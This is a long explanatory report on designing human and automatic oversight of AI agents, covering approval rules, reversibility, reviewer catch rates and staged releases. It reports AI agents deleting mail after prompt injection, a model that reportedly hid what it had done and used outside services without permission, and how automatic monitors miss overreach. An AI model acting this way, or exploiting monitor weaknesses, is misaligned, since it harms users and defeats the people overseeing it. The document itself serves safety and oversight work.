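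The new display cut the average time to spot a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. But it also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the old display. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement raised people's confidence. They had based those marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark.

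Yan's experiment varied when people made their decisions. One group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on each action as it came up. A third group, which saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on, blocked 54%.

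The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the unrequested ones. Part of this difference may come from who was answering, because anyone wary enough to choose "never" saw no prompts of that kind, and because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules. Even so, people in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, and they felt as much in control as everyone else.

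### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that these failures come from how developers build agents. Mitchell and Ghosh had earlier preferred partial human control to full autonomy. In this paper, the three argue that current agents do not support that control, and that supervising agents gradually damages the abilities people need to supervise them.

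The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator's remaining job is to step in when it fails. That job requires practice and knowledge of what is going on, and the operator now has less of both.

Mitchell and colleagues think agents make it harder for people to catch mistakes, because users have to pursue a task while also judging each step of a plan that the agent carries out faster than anyone can read. Besides automation bias, they point out that people who see the agent's answer first are more likely to agree with it. Repeated approval prompts reduce users' attention further.

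They cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Another study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), experienced programmers described shortcuts such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Passi worked on both papers, but one participant in Dissanayake's experiment also assumed the code was right because the checks had passed.

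Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later reviewers less careful. They present this as a risk and do not report a case of it.

Their claim about attention has good support. They would predict both the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers and the false confidence in the other experiments. Their claim about lasting loss of skill is less certain, because much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, rather than from people who supervised agents for months. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects. This is only weak evidence against skill loss, because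 the group was small and described its own experience.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorize as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help but consider them insufficient. Results from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support that view, at least for the display they tested.

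### When oversight works

People can improve quickly if they find out what they missed. After three tasks, Dissanayake's participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, though they did extra checks no more often. Their checks were better targeted, and they understood the results more often. Practice may explain some of the gain, but the gain shows that catch rates don't have to fall during a session. Anthropic's testers got steadily worse, but they never learned that they had approved anything dangerous.

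A visible failure also makes people look harder, though perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Someone reviewing a mostly reliable agent would nearly always be in the second situation, having just seen a run of correct work.

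Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the agent, and they need it before the action takes effect. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop provides no meaningful control if they lack an independent basis for judgment or arrive after the consequential change. At the shoe shop, the clerk should see the order and any earlier refunds in the shop's database before the payment company receives the request. The agent's summary of the complaint would repeat anything the agent had misread.

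Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. The company concedes that using it may be worse than carefully checking every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But careful review is slow. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes per task when they resolved a defect. At that pace, a clerk could review about 44 refunds in an eight-hour day, while the shop's agent handles 500.

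## Choosing which actions need a person

Nobody can carefully review everything a busy agent does, so the deployer has to decide in advance which actions the agent may never take, which need a person's approval, and which it may take on its own.

### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

The deployer first lists every action the agent's tools allow, including those the job does not require. An agent with full access to a mailbox can forward every message to a stranger, even if its only task is to draft replies. For each action, the deployer estimates the stakes, meaning the worst likely harm to anyone if the agent gets it wrong, and whether somebody could undo the action.

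In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count an action as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the sender later deletes it. A mistaken payment usually fails the second, because the money comes back only if the recipient or a bank cooperates.

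The two scores determine which of four treatments an action gets. If the stakes are high and nobody can undo the action, a person approves it each time, or the deployer removes the agent's permission if the job doesn't require it. If the stakes are high but somebody can undo the action, the agent goes ahead and the deployer leaves time to undo it. If the stakes are low, the agent acts freely and somebody checks a sample of its actions later.

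The earlier formula for a single decision can separate high stakes from low. Review saves more than it costs when *f* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose three minutes of a clerk's time costs $2, the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, and the clerk catches half of those. Review then pays for itself when a failure would cost more than $400. An office assistant that handles email and invoices might end up with these rules:

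| Action | Stakes | Can the office undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and label email | Low | Yes | Done freely, sampled later |
| Draft a reply | Low until sent | Yes | Done freely, sampled later |
| Send a reply to an outsider | High | No | Approved by a person |
| Move a message to the trash | Sometimes high | Yes, for 30 days | Done with an undo period |
| Delete a message permanently | Sometimes high | No | Forbidden |
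| Pay a known supplier up to $400 | Low, but adds up | Until the money leaves | Done with a one-day hold |
| Pay a known supplier more than $400 | High | Rarely | Approved by a person |
| Add a supplier or change bank details | High | Rarely | Forbidden |

An undo period has to last longer than it takes to notice a mistake, which is hours or even days according to Kaffes in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*. Someone also has to check for mistakes during that period. For example, a one-day hold on payments protects an office only if a clerk reads the list of pending payments before the day ends.

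Stakes and reversibility are not the only factors that matter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion but also considers how quickly someone must decide, whether anything independent of the model can verify the action, and whether an attacker can influence it. For example, anyone can email the office assistant a fake invoice, so the table limits it to known suppliers.

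The risk of an action can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Waghmare and Sufi's software requires a person's approval before an agent that has read data does anything that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to records of 2,158 agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that requires approval for every change but no reads. It would have caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added only nine approval prompts to the simpler rule's 1,895. The test used recorded runs, so it doesn't show whether a person would have refused the actions.

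Two people can easily sort the same list of actions differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools with AI help. When Sufi rated 148 of them to check the draft, again with AI help, only 75 ratings matched and 67 were stricter. Many differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change. A deployer would do well to have two people sort the list separately and apply the stricter treatment to any action they cannot agree on.

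### Why an instruction to ask first is weaker than a missing permission

If the office writes "ask before paying an invoice" in the assistant's instructions, the model is less likely to generate a payment request, but if it generates one anyway, the scaffolding sends it to the bank. The instruction may also drop out of the text the model processes, as probably happened with Summer Yue's email, or a planted message may contradict it. If the assistant has no access to the bank, any payment request fails regardless of what the text contains.

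Agents left to decide for themselves rarely ask the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short office and coding scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, which could mean moving them to the trash or deleting them permanently. Every model chose to ask the user less often when it had to do the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when using tools. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

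An explicit rule works much better. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time, and their few mistakes were asking unnecessary questions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) also found that coding agents rarely crossed a boundary even when nothing technical stopped them. Written rules are worth having, but Pochampally's cases were short, and an agent is more likely to lose track of an instruction in a long session.

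Software can't enforce some of the rules that people write for agents. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and compared their security rules with the product's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strict the comparison was. A control can block a named command, but a rule such as "never put customer secrets in logs" requires a judgment about what counts as a secret. Nothing in the file shows which rules the software will enforce, but a deployer can find out by trying each forbidden action on a test account.

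### Credentials, caps, drafts and backups

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to give it its own account instead of an employee's password. The office assistant's account can read the mailbox and save drafts, but its scaffolding has no tool for sending. An employee must press "send", which serves as approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends preferring drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows.

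The agent must also be unable to change its own limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that lets coding agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Agents need approval to edit files elsewhere in the user's home folder, because those edits could change the file that stores the agent's permissions.

For payments, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes sending an action to a person when any of three conditions holds:

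p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

where *p* is the estimated chance of success, *τ* is the lowest acceptable chance, and *B* is the agent's spending limit. The first condition is the least dependable if the estimate comes from the agent, since agents often report high confidence on tasks they get wrong. The spending limit works however confident the agent is.

A cap on each payment is not enough, because an agent limited to $400 per payment can still make 50 payments. Adding a daily limit of $2,000 restricts the loss to at most $2,000 times the number of days before somebody notices. The bank or payment software should enforce both limits.

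Backups make some deletions reversible if the agent cannot delete the backups. They cannot undo a leak, and restoring one can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file, then simulated a colleague changing another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept it, but a person had to resolve the conflict when the software and the colleague had changed the same passage.

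Tight permissions also stop useful work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two AI models that chose permissions for each task. In 11% of tasks, one model withheld a permission the agent needed, and the other did so in 21%. An office that logs blocked requests can see which limits are blocking useful work.

### How much one person can review

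Suppose the assistant serves a large office and takes 2,000 actions a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take almost 17 hours. If a person reviews only 5% of them, for three minutes each, the work takes five hours.

The shorter list is safer only if the harmful actions are on it. The share of harmful actions that review stops is

S = q × r

where *q* is the share that reaches the reviewer and *r* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose sorting sends 90% of the harmful actions to the clerk, who catches 60% of them. Review then stops 54%. A clerk who glances at all 2,000 and catches 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, stops only 14%. But if poor sorting sends just 20% of the harmful actions to the careful clerk, review stops 12%, which is worse than glancing at everything.

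The five hours are also an average. If invoices pile up at the end of the month and 300 actions need approval in one day, the clerk has 15 hours of work. The scaffolding should then leave unapproved actions waiting and never treat silence as approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests letting the agent continue with steps that do not depend on the held one, so that the business is not tempted to drop the review when a queue builds up.

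Sampling the remaining 1,900 actions adds less work but catches few rare errors. A 1% sample is 19 actions, which adds 57 minutes of review a day. If one action in a thousand is wrong, the sample will include a wrong one about once every 53 days on average. That is acceptable for mislabeled email but not for payments. Sampling is still useful because relying on limits alone assumes that people can predict the failures, a point Srikumar makes in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*.

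### Approving actions, approving plans or watching

Requiring approval for each action gives a person the most control over irreversible steps, since nothing happens until the person agrees. It also produces the most prompts, and people stop reading them closely. A good prompt asks one question that "yes" fully answers. When Pochampally answered agents' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action", the agents took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing.

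Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they read the plans. But the agent may depart from an approved plan. An office can reduce that risk by turning the plan into limits. For example, if a clerk approves paying six named suppliers a total of $3,100, the scaffolding can block a seventh payment or a higher total.

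Having a person watch the agent and interrupt it when needed suits work that is slow and easy to reverse. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example by hiding terms. Supervising made them less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but it also took more mental effort, left them less aware of the manipulative designs and reduced their sense of control. Watching also fails when an agent acts faster than a person can react, as Yue found with her inbox.

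An office can combine all three. A clerk might approve the week's payment plan, give separate approval for any invoice above $400, and watch the assistant the first time it reorganises a shared folder.

### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions, so that a person has fewer to review. Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn off approval prompts. By November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

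Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit those inside the current project without review, because programmers can usually reverse such edits. For most other actions, a quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reasons about what was flagged. If these checks block an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

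OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in a sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the blocked actions, and the other three reached the user. At the same rates, an office whose agents take 2,000 actions a day would go from 144 prompts a day, or about seven hours of careful review, to fewer than one.

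The number of harmful actions these reviewers miss depends heavily on the test. The highest figure in the table comes from a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The other figures come from the companies themselves.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real cases of Claude going too far | 17% |
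| Claude Code's auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Invented attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 142 unauthorized actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Invented cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Invented prompt injections | 0.7% |

The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases; its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. That error is especially likely when it is unclear what the user has authorised. Users can help by giving specific instructions, such as "move June's newsletters to the trash" instead of "clean up my inbox".

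In a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions at Anthropic, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%. With the same error rates, if two of the office's 2,000 daily actions were harmful, auto mode would block about eight harmless actions a day and let a harmful one through about every three days.

The main objection to auto mode is that one model approves another's actions. Backslash Security asks whether people should trust AI to secure AI, though it considers auto mode better than the manual approval it replaces. If the agent and the reviewer run on similar models, they may misread a request in the same way. The agent might also persuade the reviewer to approve an action it should block.

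To address the second problem, Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the reviewer, which sees only the user's messages and the proposed actions. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse when it could read the explanations. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval rule as an obstacle, while the reviewer's only job is to judge the action. These measures give the two models different roles, but both may still miss the same errors.

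The objection is strongest where nobody has measured what the automatic reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and is not designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. An automatic reviewer is a clear improvement for actions nobody would otherwise check. For a large payment, the office still needs a spending cap and a person who can compare the invoice with the original order.

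### How companies limit agents in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed account of working agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents already in use or on trial. They found that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five, counting only agents whose builders answered that question.

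Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another team's agent investigates faults in computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change anything. Other teams tested agents' changes in a sandbox first, or gave agents the same access rights as the employees using them. Two teams had a model score its confidence in each answer, sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

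These limits are common among teams that deployed an agent, but the study did not compare failure rates with and without the limits. The teams volunteered, many through the researchers' contacts, so careful teams may be over-represented.

Limits on coding agents have since moved away from counting steps. By April 2026, most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI ran under Auto-review, which lets an agent take thousands of actions in a sandbox without stopping. This change is easier for programmers, who can test code before releasing it, than for an office whose assistant sends letters and makes payments.

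### Remedies for careless review

Mitchell and colleagues, who argued that supervising agents wears down the skills it requires, also list remedies for developers and deployers but did not test any of them. Other studies support some of these remedies, although those studies often involved people using different technology.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Make people think before approving | The reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's | Tests with other decision aids; users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance |
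| Choose carefully what people review | Fixed limits, grouped actions, machine checks first | Mixed: automatic reviewers beat hurried testers, but users' own rules protected them less |
| Monitor the reviewer | Planted errors, timing of approvals | Planted errors can measure catch rates; their effect on everyday review is untested |
| Train people | Regular practice without AI, lessons on typical errors | Programmers caught more defects after seeing what they had missed |
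| Limit the workload | Breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks | Older research on automated systems, not AI agents |
| Design the job well | Reviewers gain nothing by approving | No test with AI agents reported |

In Yan's experiment with everyday tasks, users' own standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so an office should settle as many cases as it can with "allow" or "never".

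Two of the proposals are new, and nobody has tested either with agents. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The other looks for signs that an agent's summaries become smoother and easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance reviews. Reviewers who know that software is timing them might also leave a prompt open longer without reading it.

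Planting errors is the most useful remedy for a deployer who needs to know a reviewer's catch rate. The office could add two fake invoices a day to the clerk's queue and block their payment. If the clerk catches 28 of the 40 fakes planted over 20 working days, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. That interval includes 62.5%, the rate above which deploying with review made money in the earlier example, so the office would have to keep testing. The fakes should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because if they are easier to spot, the test will overestimate the clerk's catch rate.

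## Releasing an agent in stages

Permission limits and human review reduce the harm a failing agent can do. A deployer can start with tight limits and close review, then relax both as it gathers evidence that the agent is reliable. Suppose a large retailer wants an agent to handle 100,000 refund requests a month. The retailer counts a failure as severe if the agent pays a stranger, exposes a customer's details or loses more than $500. It could take the agent through five stages, each with a stopping rule, a condition set in advance that halts the agent.

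### Five stages and their gates

| Stage | Purpose | Evidence | Gate to the next stage | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Reject bad versions before they meet customers | Results on 1,000 past requests with known answers | No severe failure, and ordinary errors below 2% | The agent attempts a forbidden action |
| Shadow running | See the agent's choices on live requests | Differences between its proposals and the clerks' decisions | 3,000 requests with no severe error in the proposals | A proposal takes effect by accident |
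| Supervised pilot | See what happens when its actions take effect | 500 refunds, with a clerk approving each one | No severe failure, including any that a clerk stopped | A severe failure reaches a customer, or clerks miss too many planted errors |
| Limited release | Learn how the agent does without approval | Later checks on refunds for a small share of customers | Enough clean refunds to justify the next increase | A severe failure, or twice the pilot's rate of ordinary errors |
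| General release | Do the whole job | Random samples, complaints and automatic alarms | None | The same as in limited release |

In shadow running, the agent reads live requests and proposes actions, but the scaffolding doesn't carry them out, and clerks do the job as before. The agent meets unusual requests that may be missing from a set of old cases, and no customer depends on its answers. But it never faces the results of its actions. If it proposes asking a customer for a photo of the damage, no photo arrives, so shadow running tests the first decision in a long task much better than the tenth. Somebody also has to work out which was wrong when the agent and the clerk disagree.

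OpenAI uses recorded work for a similar purpose. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated deployment, based on the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. A model that misbehaved once may not do so again in a replay, because its output is partly random and the rebuilt setting is never exact. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness when it tested its long-running model this way.

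In the supervised pilot, the retailer has to count every severe mistake that a clerk stops. If it counts only the refunds that went wrong, a bad agent can pass the pilot because a careful clerk caught its mistakes, and its later mistakes will reach customers once the clerk stops checking.

### What 500 clean refunds justify

Suppose the agent handles 500 refunds in a month-long pilot with no severe failure. By the zero-failure formula, its true rate of severe failures could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At 100,000 refunds a month, that rate would produce about 600 severe failures a month. The true rate may be far lower, but 500 refunds are too few to show it.

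If the retailer will accept at most five severe failures a month, the next stage has to satisfy

n × u × (1 − r) ≤ 5

where *n* is the number of refunds that month, *u* is the highest failure rate the evidence still allows, and *r* is the share of severe failures that reviewers stop.

For the agent to handle all 100,000 refunds without review, the retailer would need to bring *u* down to 0.005%. That would take about 60,000 clean refunds, or ten years at the pilot's pace. The practical alternative is to limit *n*. With *u* at 0.6%, the agent can handle about 840 refunds without review in the next month. If those are also clean, the retailer has 1,340 clean refunds, *u* falls to 0.22%, and the limit rises to 2,200.

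| Month after the pilot | Clean refunds so far | Highest rate they allow | Refunds allowed this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.60% | 840 |
| 2 | 1,340 | 0.22% | 2,200 |
| 3 | 3,570 | 0.084% | 6,000 |
| 4 | 9,530 | 0.031% | 15,900 |
| 5 | 25,400 | 0.012% | 42,500 |
| 6 | 67,900 | 0.0044% | All 100,000 |

The volume of refunds the agent issues grows about 2.7 times each month, but only if somebody checks every refund. At three minutes each, the checking takes about 2,100 hours in month five, which is work for 13 full-time clerks. The retailer probably employs them already, since people issued these refunds before the agent did.

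Human review and restricted permissions can speed this up. If clerks approve each refund and stop 70% of severe failures, the first month's limit rises from 840 to about 2,800. Restricting permissions can rule out one kind of failure completely. For example, an agent that can only return money to the card used for the order cannot pay a stranger, whatever its error rate.

Even an agent that fails severely only once in 100,000 refunds has about a 50% chance of a severe failure in the first 67,900. The retailer should therefore decide beforehand how it will respond to one. Suppose it finds one severe failure among the first 25,400 refunds, halts the agent, investigates and decides to leave it unchanged. The highest plausible rate of severe failure is then 0.019% instead of 0.012%, and the number of refunds in month five falls from 42,500 to about 26,800. If the retailer changes the agent to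 fix the fault, it can't simply carry over the old count.

### Widening users, tasks and permissions separately

The schedule above increases only the number of refunds. A rollout can also add customers, kinds of request or permissions, and its results are easier to interpret if these change one at a time. The retailer might first add customers while keeping a $100 limit and accepting only complaints about damaged goods. Later it could keep the same customers and also accept complaints about lost parcels. If errors then rise, it knows to check the lost-parcel complaints first.

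Each way of expanding the agent's role also carries a different risk. A larger group of customers will include more people trying to cheat the agent, and a new kind of request brings cases that nobody has checked. A higher refund limit makes the agent's existing errors more expensive, even if they are no more frequent. Ten thousand correct refunds under $20 are good evidence that the agent understands complaints, but they barely test it against what fraudsters will try when it can refund $500.

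### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic published test results at each stage of releasing its browser agent, which reads pages, clicks links and fills out forms with the user's logins. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It asked for trusted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical. It blocked the agent from some types of website, including financial services, and advised testers not to use it on sites with legal or medical information.

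The main danger was prompt injection. In one test, Claude followed instructions in a planted email and deleted the user's messages without asking. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and could hardly imagine releasing such agents without complete protection.

The criticism applies more to a general release than to this pilot. Anthropic measured both rates in a mode that let Claude act on its own, but by default the agent asked before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. A thousand volunteers who know the risk can also avoid their bank's website. But people approve most prompts they see, so the confirmations would not have stopped every attack.

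Anthropic wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before widening access. It gave no figure, so outsiders could not tell when the agent had met this condition. In November 2025 it opened the agent to all Max subscribers, with a new model and better safeguards. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that about 1% of attacks now succeeded in a test where an automated attacker made 100 attempts in each setting. The company said even 1% "represents meaningful risk".

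In 2026 Anthropic opened the agent to every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack succeeded against the newest models on the original test, so the company replaced it with stronger attacks from professional security testers. On the new test, the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 let 16.7% of attacks through. The current safeguards stopped every attack on three of the newest models and let 0.3% through on a fourth, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic judged the successful attacks low in severity.

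The protection that let through about 1% of attacks in November let through 16.7% in a harder test. The tests also differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to show that a release threshold such as "below 1%" means little without a description of the attacker. The current 0% may also rise against next year's attacks. All these rates come from Anthropic's own tests, and none measures how often attackers reached the pilot's users or succeeded against them. The pilot could still have improved the safeguards, because Anthropic trains its models on attacks found by monitoring real use as well as on those from its testers.

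The final step also gave more people access and, by default, let the agent approve its own actions when an automatic reviewer judged them safe. Anthropic had already used this kind of reviewer in Claude Code, but because both changes happened at the same time, it will be harder to tell which was responsible if successful attacks increase.

### OpenAI's path from Operator to staged reviews

OpenAI introduced Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for US subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. In July 2025 it built Operator's browser control into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and was available on cheaper plans. By late 2026 its products included always-on agents with their own computers. Each step brought in more users and gave the agents more permissions.

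The release requirement that OpenAI published during this period covered only severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" such harm before OpenAI deploys a model with high capability in a dangerous area, such as cyberattacks. An unwanted grocery order like the one Operator placed is far below that threshold. Deployers therefore could not assume that an agent was reliable at ordinary work just because OpenAI had released it.

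Reaching a threshold in this framework can also raise the requirements for a release without blocking it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

Later that month, OpenAI did stop a release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model tried to hide what it had or had not done and went beyond its tasks without asking permission, including by using outside services. Deployers would care about these failures, so OpenAI's release gate had become more relevant to everyday use.

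The news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, an awkward time to lose a new product, so the decision is stronger evidence that the release gate constrained the company. But press accounts describe the bar in words rather than numbers, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI held earlier models to the same one. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

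OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move, and the review covers its safeguards as well as the model itself. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes what changes at each step:

- In research, the model works in a sandbox without internet access, because OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm.
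- In staff use, it can reach the internet, Slack and the company's source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions and replays old Codex sessions to see how it behaves.
- For public release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes a system card and reviews the alarms from staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

OpenAI treats the move to staff use as a large increase in risk because the model can then affect the company's own systems. Its experience with the long-running model supports requiring a review before that step. The order of the stages and the subjects of each review are public, but 日本時事新聞's account does not give the results a model needs to pass. After release, OpenAI still offers its strongest cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to experts it has vetted.

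### OpenClaw's open release

The programmer Peter Steinberger first published the code for OpenClaw, under an earlier name, in late 2025. Anyone could download it, connect it to an email account and choose its permissions. With an open release like this, the developer can't start with a small group of users and decide when to admit everyone else. Outsiders can also read the code and repair faults, which customers of a closed product can't do.

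Each OpenClaw user has to run their own staged rollout. Summer Yue's small test inbox was a sensible first stage, but her next stage gave the agent full permission to delete real mail.

A developer who finds a dangerous fault in open software can publish a fix, but can't make people install it and can't disable the copies on their computers. The recall Marcus proposed would have the same difficulty. Anthropic, by contrast, can withdraw its browser agent from every customer.

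### Driverless cars and new drugs

California regulates self-driving cars in stages, because companies wanted to use them before anyone could prove them safe. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing a car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and offering it to the public. These roughly match the supervised pilot, limited release and general release of an agent. The main difference is that the department decides when a company may move to the next stage, and can send it back to an earlier one.

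In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. The case shows that a regulator can enforce a stopping rule but may depend on the company for the facts.

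Driving is a single activity, so a permit can name the roads, speeds and weather a company has tested. It also happens in public, where other people usually see a crash. Agents do many kinds of work, and a wrong refund or a leaked file can go unnoticed for months. Car companies have to build each vehicle, which slows their expansion even without a rule. A developer can give an agent to millions of people in a day unless somebody imposes a limit.

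Drug trials offer a closer model for using numbers in a staged release. Researchers typically test a new drug first on 20 to 100 people, mainly to check safety and dosage, then on up to several hundred patients, and then on 300 to 3,000. A side effect that appears in none of 3,000 people could still affect one user in 1,000, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes.

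Deployers could copy two practices from these trials. The retailer could assign requests at random to the agent or a clerk and compare their errors to see whether the agent is worse than the people it replaces. It could also let someone with no stake in the launch see the results first and order a halt, as independent monitoring boards do in many large trials.

The analogy with drug trials fails because pharmacies sell the same drug that was tested, while an agent may run on a different model next month. A drug's side effects mainly harm patients who agreed to take it, but an agent can harm people who never chose to deal with it. Attackers can also search for ways to make an agent fail. A flaw in the model can then affect every customer on the same day, whereas patients usually react to a drug one by one.

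### How staging can fail

An agent can pass a pilot because the pilot's cases are easy. Suppose the retailer's pilot includes only customers who have an order number, but 10% of all requests come without one, and the agent fails severely on 5% of those. The pilot could show no failures, yet the agent would cause about 500 severe failures a month at full volume.

Anthropic's pilot had a mild version of this problem. Advising users to avoid sensitive websites protected them, but meant that Anthropic learned less about those sites. The retailer can put its difficult requests through shadow running first, where a wrong proposal costs nobody money.

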